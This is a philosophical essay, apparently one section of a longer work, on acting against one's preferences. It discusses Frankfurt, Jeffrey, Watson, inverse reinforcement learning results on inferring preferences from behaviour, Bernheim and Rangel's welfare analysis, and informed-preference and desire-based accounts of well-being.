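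In a better-known example, the person's judgement is much worse than his action. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, because Jim is Miss Watson's property. When two men looking for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he feels he has done wrong. Jonathan Bennett brought the example into philosophy in 1974. Nomy Arpaly later used it to argue that people can act for good reasons while believing they are acting badly. On her account, Huck protects Jim because he has come to see him as a person like himself, although he never concludes that he should help.

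Arpaly makes a similar argument using her own example, Emily, who has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. Each time Emily reconsiders, she dismisses her growing restlessness and sadness. One day she quits on impulse. She has good reasons to quit, since her talents lie elsewhere, and she responds to them better by acting on impulse than she did by deliberating. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily and Huck still reason badly, because they ignore their own conclusions. That may be so, but it concerns whether they are rational and doesn't settle what they prefer.

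It is more natural to say that Huck sincerely judged one thing and preferred another than to say that he acted against his preference when he protected Jim. If his preference was his judgement, the two men would have given him what he preferred by searching the raft, which can't be right. Like a nurse who offers to hold a frightened patient's arm, they gave him a chance to have help doing what he thought he ought to do, and he lied to get rid of them. Hare might say that Huck's "ought" only repeats what the adults around him think, but then it is hard to see why he feels so guilty. A judgement about what is best can come from a bad upbringing, and a person may care more about something they have never put into words.

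### Preferences about preferences

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in caring about which of their desires move them. His unwilling addict wants to take the drug but also wants to stay off it, and wants to act on the second desire. The willing addict has the same craving but is glad to have it. Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on a *wanton*. All three may take the drug, but only the unwilling addict takes it against his will. For Frankfurt, caring about which desires move you requires more than wanting to have a desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving, to understand what her patients go through, without wanting to act on it.

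Richard Jeffrey expressed a similar idea in 1974 in the language of decision theory. In his theory people rank propositions, and "she prefers refraining to smoking" is a proposition, so she can rank it too. Let *S* stand for smoking and *R* for refraining. A reluctant smoker might have these preferences:

*S* ≻ *R*, but (*R* ≻ *S*) ≻ (*S* ≻ *R*)

A smoker can prefer smoking to refraining and also prefer to be someone who would rather refrain. These preferences are consistent because they are about different things. On Jeffrey's account, when she smokes she acts on the first preference and goes against only the second, which is about what preferences to have. Frankfurt would add that she identifies with the desire to refrain, so the craving moves her like an outside force.

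Second-order preferences can also explain what troubles the woman with the form. Each day she prefers to leave it until tomorrow, so on most definitions she isn't acting against her preferences. But she may wish she didn't prefer to delay, just as Jeffrey's smoker wishes not to prefer smoking. The man in the shed may likewise wish that he cared less about spiders. This explanation doesn't fit Darwin, because he had no desire to jump that he could wish to be rid of.

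In a 1975 paper, Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire. If having a craving isn't enough to make it what the woman really wants, then having a wish to be rid of it isn't enough either. She could also wish that she cared less about her health, so that she could smoke in peace. A third-order desire to side with one wish or the other would raise the same question again. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can identify with a desire decisively, which ends the series. Watson replied that if people can do this at all, they can do it with an ordinary desire, so higher-order desires are unnecessary.

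Watson also thinks that people deciding what to do ask what is worth doing, and seldom ask which of their desires they want to have. He imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She disowns the urge because she sees nothing good in acting on it, and she can see that without having a view about her own desires. Watson concludes that the important distinction is between desiring something and valuing it. This is convincing in the mother's case, but it relies again on the kind of judgement that failed in Huck's.

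Second-order preferences can also come from a bad upbringing. A gay man who grew up thinking of his desires as shameful may love another man and wish that he preferred women. If this second-order preference counted as his real preference, he would be acting against it by living with the man he loves. The smoker's wish to be free of her craving seems to deserve more weight than his wish to be free of his love, even though both wishes are second-order. If so, the reason is probably that her wish fits much else that she cares about, such as her health and her money, while his rests on a belief that his desires are shameful, which he may come to reject.

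### The job a preference does

*Functionalists* define a mental state by what it does, much as an artificial heart is a heart because it pumps blood, whatever it is made of. For them, a preference is any state that plays the role of a preference, which includes combining with beliefs to produce choices. Most defer to our best theories for the exact role, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

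Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use this reliance on theories to argue that preferences are real. Scientists treat electrons as real because their best theories of matter need them. The best theories of how people decide refer to beliefs and desires, so economists, like other scientists, should treat these states as real unless they have special reasons to doubt the theories. An economist can accept this and still use only choices as evidence, just as archaeologists study pots to learn about the people who used them.

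Dietrich and List also show why evidence other than choices can be useful. A dinner guest like Erna, who holds back when the fruit comes round, may be following a rule of politeness or hoping to impress her host. She would make the same choices either way, but there can still be a fact about why she made them, and her answer to a frank question might help reveal it. Similarly, there can be a fact about whether the woman outside the bar preferred to smoke, even if her smoking doesn't settle it.

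A preference can presumably fail to guide a particular choice and still be a preference, just as a heart can miss a beat and still be a heart. Which failures are possible depends on the theory. If the best theory explains every choice by beliefs, constraints and preferences, then any influence on the volunteer that was neither a belief nor a constraint was a preference, and he preferred the bananas. If the best theory is more like Bernheim and Rangel's, preferences guide people most of the time and cues sometimes take over. Under functionalism, the disagreement about Hausman's two totals becomes a question for research, which is an advantage because nobody could answer it by thinking about the word "preference". The disadvantage is that we can't be sure who acted against a preference until the science is more settled.

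Functionalists can also deny that Quinn's man prefers turning radios on, because his disposition does very little of what a preference does. He presumably doesn't save up for radios, look forward to finding one or feel disappointed when one is broken. Some philosophers think that he lacks a preference because he feels no attraction to turning radios on, and that no list of causes and effects could supply that feeling. But a preference for one pension plan over another may involve hardly any feeling, so attraction can't be essential to all preferences.

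*The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) defines preferences by their biological function. An animal has many needs but can do only a few things at once, so it benefits from brain states that represent how valuable each available action is likely to be. Spurrett calls these states preferences. Experiments have found what look like examples in monkeys that earned juice by moving their eyes to one target or another. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, activity in the brain circuits that control eye movement varied with how much juice each movement was likely to earn. Such states need not be conscious or play any part in deliberation, so rats have preferences in this sense, and some insects probably do too.

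Representing values takes time and energy, and Spurrett thinks evolution often produces simpler mechanisms instead. A car's airbag goes off when a sensor detects a crash, without comparing the benefits of going off with those of staying folded. Some sea slugs eat almost anything, and would eat their own eggs if laying them did not release a hormone that suppresses eating. The hormone works without the slug rating its eggs as bad food. Larger animals may switch from foraging to fleeing when danger passes some threshold, without comparing every action available to them.

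Startle works like the airbag, which explains how Darwin could jump without ranking jumping above keeping still. The man in the shed may have switched to fleeing, so that his wish for the bicycle no longer affected what he did. Spurrett adds that very hungry animals tolerate more danger before they flee, so this kind of switch can still depend on what the animal stands to gain or lose. That fits the finding that people get closer to what they fear when someone urges them on.

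Spurrett's account is less helpful with the cigarette. If the brain's heightened response to drug cues represents the value of smoking, the woman prefers to smoke in his sense, whatever she thinks about it. He also doubts that the brain keeps all its values in one place. The systems that direct attention may have their own copies, and he mentions abstinent addicts who still turn towards signs of the drug. The woman could therefore have several conflicting preferences at once, and nothing in the account makes one of them more hers than the others. This would not trouble Spurrett, because he is explaining animals such as rats and insects, and he warns that human choice is more complicated.

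The working definition can borrow from functionalism without describing brain circuits. A preference is then an evaluation of one option as better than another, and a person has it if it helps to explain what they do across many situations, including what they choose, plan, give up and regret, and what help they accept. This definition doesn't have to specify which conditions are normal, because no single situation has to reveal the preference. It also allows for a preference like Huck's, which conflicts with his stated judgement but explains why he lied.

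On this definition, the woman outside the bar acts against her preference if she evaluates not smoking as better and that evaluation explains most of her behaviour, including what she does while the craving lasts. For example, she might stay at home to avoid the packet, and hand it over with relief when someone offers to take it. The volunteer and the man in the shed qualify in the same way. The woman with the form does not, at least if her delay is simple present bias, because she really does prefer to have a pension, really does prefer each day to wait until tomorrow, and never acts against either preference.

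For some people, no single evaluation fits their behaviour much better than another. A smoker who gladly hands over their cigarettes on some nights and snatches them back on others may have no settled preference to act against.

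## Working out preferences from behaviour that does not always follow them

An observer can't see how the woman outside the bar evaluates smoking and has to infer it from what she does. Suppose she could have smoked on ten evenings and did so on four. Three different assumptions about how she gets from preferring something to doing it lead to three different conclusions about her preference.

She may usually do what she prefers but sometimes slip at random. Researchers often write this as:

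*P*(smoke) = exp(*αd*) / (1 + exp(*αd*))

Here exp is the exponential function, *d* is how much more she values smoking than refraining, and *α* is how reliably she picks the option she values more. If *α* is 0, she is equally likely to smoke or refrain. A 4 in 10 probability of smoking requires *αd* to be about −0.41, so she prefers not to smoke. She values refraining more by 0.41 units if *α* is 1, but by 4.1 units if *α* is 0.1, so the observer's estimate of how strong her preference is depends on the value they assumed for *α*.

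Alternatively, a craving may take over on some evenings and make her smoke regardless of her preference. In that case, we can infer nothing about her preference from the four cigarettes. She refrained whenever she was in control, so she prefers not to smoke, perhaps very strongly.

Or she may prefer to smoke every evening, but a sense of duty stops her on six of them, much as it got Davidson out of bed to brush his teeth.

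More detail helps only a little. Suppose somebody held out a packet on exactly the four evenings when she smoked. Four random slips would fall on those evenings only once in 210 times, so random slips look unlikely. But the packet could have set off a craving, or a friend's invitation could have weakened her sense of duty. Even the random-slip model can still fit if it lets her preference vary with the packet. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a standard model of this kind can fit any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, but the preferences it yields may not be the person's own.

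### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Computer scientists call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning*, and some of them hope to use it to teach AI systems what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour can establish by itself. They describe a person with a *reward function* *R*, which plays the part of preferences by giving every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A *planner* *p* turns the reward function into a *policy* *π*, which lists what the person does in each situation:

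*p*(*R*) = *π*

The planner *p* contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the policy *π* and wants to recover the reward function *R*. But any reward function is compatible with any policy, because *p* could be a planner that produces *π* regardless of *R*.

Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any preference. Watching the woman for another year wouldn't change this, since the theorem holds even for an observer who already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Not knowing her preferences also makes helping her risky. Whatever a helper does, she might have preferences by which it falls short of the best choice by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

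Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By this measure, three absurd accounts of the woman do very well:

- She cares about nothing, and her planner is a script of everything she does.
- She gives a score of 1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else, and always picks the highest score.
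- She gives a score of −1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else, and always picks the lowest score.

Any account that predicts her behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three absurd accounts adds only a few lines of code to that description, so all three are close to the simplest possible. The account that assigns a score of 1 to whatever she does is also close to revealed preference theory, since it implies that she wanted every cigarette she smoked.

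Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account from its opposite. If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit her behaviour, then so do −*R* and a planner that flips the sign of each score before using it. The two sign changes cancel, and they add almost nothing to the program's length. Her behaviour therefore fits the account that she hates smoking and sometimes gives in, but also the account that she loves it and is very bad at getting what she wants. Rubinstein and Salant's imaginary person, who always picks the option that scores lowest, is an extreme case of the same reversal.

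Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account would be much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is irrational. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias.

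This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a very complex account can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if the behaviour really comes from somebody pursuing what they want imperfectly. The same reasoning would also count against simplicity in physics. Physicists could always replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists every event in history, yet few of them think simplicity is useless for finding the real laws.

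I think the comparison with physics weakens the conjecture but doesn't show that Occam's razor can identify a person's preferences. The shortest program for a human being may not divide into a part that wants and a part that plans, and some critics doubt that there is a rational agent inside the person. Even if the program does divide that way, an observer who relied on simplicity would be deciding whether the woman loves or hates smoking based on a difference of two minus signs.

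People judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

### Building known biases into the inference

One way to supply such assumptions is to write down the biases that psychologists have found. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, begin with someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A program that treats each cigarette as a random slip would soon infer that this person likes smoking, because random slips wouldn't happen every day.

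A *hyperbolic* formula models present bias by multiplying the value of something *d* days away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where a larger *k* means a steeper discount. *Naive* agents don't foresee that they will abandon their plans, whereas *sophisticated* agents do.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with agents who walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, given the route.

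In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and once took the long route to eat at the café. A program that did not allow for the bias inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and that the café visit was a random mistake. The program that allowed for it put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59 per cent. It gave the detour more weight than the two doughnut shop visits because someone who likes doughnuts best has no reason to walk further to avoid them. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café.

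That is a slim majority, with a margin of error of 7 points. In another experiment, people didn't know what the agent liked or which places the agent knew were open. They explained Alice's route by false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than by temptation. For instance, she might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, or she might have liked the second one better.

The agents were drawings on a grid with no real preferences to check the answers against, so the experiments test whether the program's assumptions roughly match people's, not whether those assumptions are true. The list of biases written into the program largely determines its answer before it is given any evidence. In the case of the ten evenings, a program that allowed for craving but not for an excessive sense of duty would infer that the woman prefers not to smoke, while one that allowed for duty but not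 for craving would infer the opposite.

An observer who assumes the right bias but gets its size slightly wrong can also misjudge preferences badly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the three most common models of how people turn preferences into behaviour. In all three, people discount the future at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer assumes even a very slightly wrong rate, the inferred preferences may be almost unrelated to the real ones.

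Suppose an action brings a pleasure of 90 today and a pain of 100 tomorrow. Someone who multiplies tomorrow's pain by 0.9 is indifferent to this combination, so they would behave the same way if it were absent or if both numbers were a thousand times larger. An observer who assumes the multiplier is 0.91 would count the original combination as a loss of 1 and the larger one as a loss of 1,000. The theorem describes the worst case, and many real errors will be milder, but an observer who sees only behaviour can't tell how bad their own error is.

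Inferring preferences from behaviour can still be useful. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe how researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers rarely feel compelled to take a route they do not want, so it is fairly safe to assume that they mostly choose the routes they prefer. In general, though, Rawat and Rust say that recovering preferences requires strong assumptions that are hard to verify, and that there has been little work on people who reason imperfectly.

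### Ranking only what is never contradicted

Bernheim and Rangel, whose addiction model assumes that cues make people smoke by mistake, later looked for a method that depends less on any theory of the mind. They set it out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the working-paper version of an article published in 2009. It describes each choice by a menu *X* and an *ancillary condition* *d*, which is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how anyone evaluates the result. Examples are the time of the decision, the way a form presents the options, and which option is the default. Their rule is:

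*x* *P*\* *y* if and only if, for every (*X*, *d*) in which both *x* and *y* are available, the person does not choose *y*

*x* ranks above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when they could have had *x*. A single contrary choice leaves the two unranked. However erratic the choices are, the rule never produces a circle in which *x* ranks above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*, provided the person would choose something from every menu. It also never contradicts a choice that it counts, because no option can rank above one that the person has picked over it.

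On the ten evenings the menu was always {smoke, refrain}, and the woman chose each option at least once, so the rule does not rank them, even though she refrained more often. Bernheim and Rangel reject counting because an observer can always divide situations more finely and change the totals, and because a rare situation may be the one in which a person sees their options most clearly.

The rule becomes more informative if the observer first removes *suspect* choices, meaning those where independent evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. They may have overlooked something, forgotten a relevant fact, or predicted the consequences badly. A choice is a mistake if it is suspect and the person's other choices contradict it. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left. Nobody infers from the resulting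 accidents that they want to be run over, because they choose differently when they notice the traffic.

The result for the ten evenings depends on which ones the observer removes.

| Evenings removed as suspect | Choices that remain | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | Smokes on 4, refrains on 6 | None |
| All four on which she smoked | Refrains on 6 | Refraining above smoking |
| Three of the four on which she smoked | Smokes on 1, refrains on 6 | None |
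| All six on which she refrained | Smokes on 4 | Smoking above refraining |

Bernheim and Rangel would remove the four cigarettes by citing evidence from neuroscience that drug cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of how rewarding the drug will be. An observer could remove the other six evenings if, say, she had wrongly believed that the bar fined people for smoking outside. In the third row, a single cigarette with no evidence against it cancels the whole ranking. This caution protects her from an observer who is too ready to explain her choices away, but the method will often produce no ranking for people whose behaviour is mixed.

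The method has trouble with someone who has smoked for thirty years and knows exactly how little she will enjoy the next cigarette. She fully understands her options, so in Bernheim and Rangel's main sense she makes no mistake, even if an impulse makes her act against her preference. They add in a footnote that evidence of impairments that stop people from doing what they want could also be relevant. That would cover her, but the observer would then need to know what she wants before deciding which of her choices to count.

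Someone also has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the option, so a sandwich when hungry and a sandwich when full are different options, and choosing only the first involves no conflict. If craving is also part of the option, the ten evenings contain no conflict either, and the woman prefers to smoke whenever she has a craving.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would change if somebody else made the decision. The woman would be just as hungry if a friend chose her lunch, but the time at which *she* decides would change. The test is harder to apply to a craving, which affects both how the cigarette will feel and how she chooses. Hunger also affects both the experience and the choice, as the snack experiment in Amsterdam showed. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts will draw the line in different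 places. Bernheim has since written, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that he no longer fully agrees with all his earlier positions, including those in the 2009 article.

### Signs of an override

If the observer can learn more about the four evenings when the woman smoked, five kinds of evidence might suggest that something overrode her preference, though each can mislead.

Beth may have taken precautions, such as leaving her money at home or taking a longer route to avoid a shop that sells cigarettes. Like a dose of disulfiram at breakfast, these show only what she preferred when she took them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices made in advance can't settle whether advance choices are the better guide. Someone deciding in advance isn't tempted, but may also have forgotten how good a cigarette feels. Or Beth might take the longer route just because she enjoys walking. People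 who don't foresee their lapses take no precautions, so a lack of precautions proves little. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that people who foresee their own present bias may want to lock up their savings, but its method for inferring present bias from choices assumes that people foresee it.

Regret is easier to find but less reliable as evidence of what a person preferred. The pleasure of a cigarette comes before most of its harms, so a person who wanted it at the time may well be sorry the next morning. They may also say they are sorry to please their family. Bernheim and Rangel look more specifically for people who call a choice a mistake because they overlooked or misunderstood a fact, which an observer can check by testing what they knew. A smoker's regret is informative if she thought the cigarettes were nicotine-free,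 but if she knew everything about them, her regret doesn't show what she preferred when she lit one.

If a smoker would smoke just as much on a given evening whatever a cigarette cost her, her behaviour may not depend on weighing one option against another. Darwin's jump back from a snake behind glass was presumably like this. However, very strong preferences are also insensitive to incentives. Bobby Sands would not have ended his hunger strike for any sum of money, and nobody thinks his refusal to eat was a reflex. A response to incentives doesn't rule out an override either, since a payment can lead a smoker to stay at home, away from the cues she can't resist.

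A movement that begins too early for a decision, such as a flinch, isn't a choice. Timing also exposed the people who tried to fake a flinch for Ekman. Lighting a cigarette takes several seconds, which is enough time to decide. The speed of a decision is harder to interpret. People may decide quickly on impulse or because they know exactly what they like, and they may hesitate because they are struggling with temptation or because they hardly care either way. All four of her cigarettes followed the offer of a packet, which might suggest that the offers overrode her preference, but behaviour can depend on circumstances without going against a preference, as when people put up umbrellas only when it rains.

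Finally, a brain scan or a racing pulse might show that she was having a craving. This would make an override more plausible, but a dying man who is glad to smoke might have the same craving and pulse. To show an override, the observer has to know which brain activity is her preference and which is interfering with it.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a game of poker. Alice has a very good hand, but Bob is betting as if his is better. She stays in. She may want to win money, and expect to because her cards are good. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and expect him to because he seems confident. Staying in fits both explanations, although the preferences are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the parts labelled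 "cards" and "behaviour" really do represent those things, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

### What the observer has to assume

The timing of a reflex is the evidence that comes closest to avoiding a prior judgement about mistakes. It shows, as a matter of fact, that a muscle moved before the brain could have decided, but this establishes only that Darwin didn't choose to jump. To conclude that he jumped *against* his preference, an observer has to assume that he still held the resolution he had made a moment earlier.

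Using evidence that someone misread their options requires a slightly stronger assumption. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a man who chooses one thing when he hears the options described and another when part of the description is in writing. If he is blind, almost everyone would trust the choice he made after hearing the full description. That assumes informed choices are better evidence of what he wants than uninformed ones, which is hard to dispute, but his choices could not show that it is true.

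Craving requires an even stronger assumption, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which choice reflects the woman's preferences. One person may say that she judges best on Sunday, when there is no packet in front of her, while another may say that she appreciates what a cigarette is worth to her only on Tuesday. Asking her which choice she wants others to respect would not settle the disagreement, because her answer would be another choice made at one time or the other.

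Armstrong and Mindermann's own definition of an override has the same limitation. One agent overrides another's preferences by putting the other agent in a situation where its actions score badly by those preferences. They were thinking of manipulation, from misleading advertisements to forced brain surgery, though a friend holding out a packet also fits. But the score depends on which preferences the observer has already attributed to the person. Someone who buys a useless gadget after seeing an advertisement may have been manipulated or may be satisfying a newly acquired taste for gadgets, and both accounts predict the same purchases.

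Offering the woman help while the craving lasts gives better evidence than most of this, because it shows what she does under temptation. Suppose that on the eleventh evening a friend offers to take the packet away, and she hands it over with relief. This fits the view that craving was overriding a preference not to smoke. But someone who thinks she loves smoking and has too strong a sense of duty can say that she handed it over out of duty, and was relieved only because she no longer felt guilty. To reject that explanation, the observer has to assume that people who are relieved to lose their cigarettes didn't really want to smoke them. Nearly everyone would accept this assumption, but watching her on more evenings would not prove it.

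## Whether satisfying preferences can still be what makes a life go well

Suppose that on Tuesday the woman outside the bar still preferred not to smoke, but smoked anyway. The cigarette then seems to have left her worse off. But many economists judge how well people are doing by what they choose, and by that standard she gained. The standard rests on a *preference-satisfaction account* of welfare, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they prefer. A preference counts as satisfied when the preferred thing happens, even if the person isn't pleased by it or never finds out.

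### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes these accounts by which preferences they count. *Actual* accounts count whatever a person prefers when choosing. *Informed* accounts count only preferences that the person can form with accurate information and careful judgement. They also require some consistency, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water shouldn't also prefer water to tea. But they allow gaps in the person's knowledge and some conflict among their preferences. *Ideal* accounts allow neither, and count what the person would prefer with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning.

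The table applies each account to the five cases, treating a preference as an evaluation and not as a pattern of choice.

| | Actual preferences | Informed preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin jumps back from the snake | Slightly worse off, since he wanted to keep still | The same, since he knew the glass would protect him | Unclear, since an ideal Darwin might not care about flinching |
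| A volunteer on a starvation diet eats two bananas | Worse off, if he still preferred the diet | The same, since he knew what extra food would do to the study | Worse off, if he would still have joined the study knowing everything |
| A man with a phobia leaves his bicycle in the shed | Worse off, unless he thought the spider was dangerous and preferred to leave | Worse off even then, unless he would rather do without the bicycle than face the terror | Much the same as for informed preferences |
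| A woman lights a cigarette outside a bar | Worse off, unless the craving changed her preference | Worse off, even if the craving made her expect too much pleasure | Worse off, if she would refrain knowing everything |
| A woman leaves a pension form in a drawer | She gets what she prefers each day, but not the pension she also prefers | Worse off, if she would have acted on learning how long she would delay | Worse off, since a perfect planner would foresee the delay |

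If preferences were choices, the bananas, the retreat from the shed, the cigarette and the delay would all count as gains. On the evaluative reading, an override means someone doesn't get what they prefer, and an account based on actual preferences already counts that as a loss.

Mistaken preferences are a harder problem for actual accounts. Dickinson preferred to eat watermelon, got some, and found it disgusting. Defenders can reply that satisfying a mistaken preference often frustrates weightier ones, such as Dickinson's preference for a breakfast he could enjoy. According to Fumagalli, who defends informed accounts, most philosophers and economists who write about welfare still think such mistakes count heavily against actual accounts.

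### Advice from a perfect self

Ideal accounts remove all of a person's mistakes, which can produce bad advice. In the earlier numerical example of Bernheim and Rangel's model, a woman who could always resist a cigarette would do best to go to the bar every evening, while the actual woman does best at home. If her good were whatever her perfect counterpart would want for herself, she ought to go to the bar, where she has an even chance of smoking.

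The usual fix is to ask what the perfect counterpart would want *for the actual woman*, given her weaknesses. The counterpart then advises her to stay at home. The philosopher David Sobel, who criticises ideal accounts, calls this change "a step in the right direction".

Sobel still thinks the project is misguided. To compare all the lives open to the woman, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and one mind may not be able to hold all of that knowledge. Someone who has lived every other kind of life can hardly also know how a sheltered life feels to a person who has known nothing else. Don Loeb objects that the adviser would be so unlike the woman that it is hard to see why even its wishes for her should bear on her good. Connie Rosati adds a related objection, that the woman might see no reason to defer to this fully informed person's judgements.

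The account may also be empty. If complete information includes the truth about what is good for people, the account implies only that what is good for a person is what someone who knew what was good for her would want.

These objections are strong, and ideal accounts help little when the problem is an override. A woman who has smoked for thirty years already knows what the next cigarette will be like and what it will do to her, so she doesn't need an omniscient adviser to tell her that she would rather not have it. An employee who thinks her employer's shares are safer than a diversified fund does need information, but a leaflet could probably provide it.

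### A rational agent inside a faulty shell

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so their options were the same. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

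Many behavioural economists would call this a bias and try to work out what the students would have done without it. Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that nobody can say which figure is the mistake. Being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. The Amsterdam snack experiment raises the same difficulty. Hungry and satisfied workers chose differently, but their choices don't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the rational choice.

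Infante and colleagues argue that purification makes sense only if each person contains a rational agent with a settled ranking of options such as mugs and snacks, inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. Economists describe the shell in detail but don't explain how the agent reasons. To show what is missing, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, but is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner would not necessarily be immune to this effect, because intelligence, memory and willpower would help him get what he wants but don't determine how much he should want cake.

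They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing. Mugs and cakes can't be ranked by price in this way.

Fumagalli replies that informed accounts don't need an inner agent, because their requirements apply to the preference itself, not the process that produced it. An economist can check whether someone understood the options, and whether their preferences are circular, without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner inside them. Fumagalli's example is Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, which leaves options unranked when choices conflict and neither side is a mistake. *The Econ within or the Econ above* similarly defends purification by distinguishing *structural* rationality, which is whether a person's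 attitudes fit together, from *procedural* rationality, which is how the person reasons.

Fumagalli thinks that when people's valuations of a good vary, economists can often still set limits on what it is worth to them. The typical student in the mug experiment gains by buying a mug for $2 and loses by buying one for $9. There may be no answer to whether the student gains or loses at prices between $3.12 and $7.12.

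This reply answers the charge that informed accounts must assume an inner agent, but it limits what they can settle. The Amsterdam workers knew what apples and Mars bars were, so information can't decide between the choices they made when hungry and those they made when full. Fumagalli also argues that satisfying informed preferences tends to bring people more of what matters to their welfare than satisfying uninformed ones. That is probably true, but it relies on some other idea of what matters, so it can't show that welfare *consists* in satisfying informed preferences.

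The objection has much less force against a real override. To purify the students' valuations, an economist has to construct a preference that none of them may ever have had. The woman who hands over her packet with relief already has the relevant preference. She has it in mind as she smokes but can't act on it, and an observer can recognise it without imagining a more rational version of her. Infante and colleagues' best examples involve people whose preferences shift with their surroundings, which is a different problem from people acting against a stable preference.

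### Attraction and craving

The volunteer in Keys's starvation study poses a problem that information can't solve. He wanted to keep to the diet because it would help starving civilians. Every account in the table implies that eating the bananas made him worse off, because it frustrated that preference. But he was starving, and a little food may well have been good for him. If his lapse did any harm, it harmed the study and the people it was meant to help.

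Heathwood (2019) gives a more ordinary example in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* You and a friend both long for the last slice of pizza. You pretend to be full and let your friend have it, because that seems the decent thing to do. You crave the slice all evening but would not change your decision. You surely made a sacrifice, but if getting what you prefer is what benefits you, then you made none, because you got the outcome you preferred.

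Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses of "desire". In the *behavioural* sense, people desire whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who gives up a slice of pizza on purpose must have wanted to. In the other sense, people desire something only if it genuinely attracts them, so that it appeals to them and they look forward to it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood borrows a case from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who is about to go for a walk in the country when he hears that a depressed acquaintance needs company. He visits the man instead, but with a sinking heart, because only the walk attracts him. On Heathwood's theory, only desires of the second kind affect how well a person's life goes, so Gosling and the person who gives up the pizza both lose out by doing what they chose.

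The same distinction is meant to deal with compulsion. Derek Parfit imagined someone injecting you with an addictive drug and then supplying you with it for life. You wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose and satisfy it at once. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, though going without for more than an hour would hurt. If each satisfied desire made your life better, the addiction would greatly improve your life, which is absurd. On Heathwood's theory, satisfying a desire doesn't make your life better if the desire involves no attraction to its object. This also applies to the desire of Quinn's man who turns on radios.

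Craving is a harder test, because people often are attracted to what they crave. Heathwood counts an urge for a cigarette as a desire of the relevant kind. In one of his examples, a smoker resists intense cravings for a month because he knows that smoking causes cancer. He always does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, but the month is miserable. If he then died of an unrelated aneurysm, he would have been better off smoking. Both judgements seem right, and the theory can explain them because he was attracted to the cigarettes.

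So the woman outside the bar also gets something of value from her cigarette, even if she is acting against her preference. But the theory need not imply that smoking is good for her overall, because over the coming decades she will want to climb stairs without wheezing and to see her friends grow old. These things will attract her at least as much as cigarettes do now.

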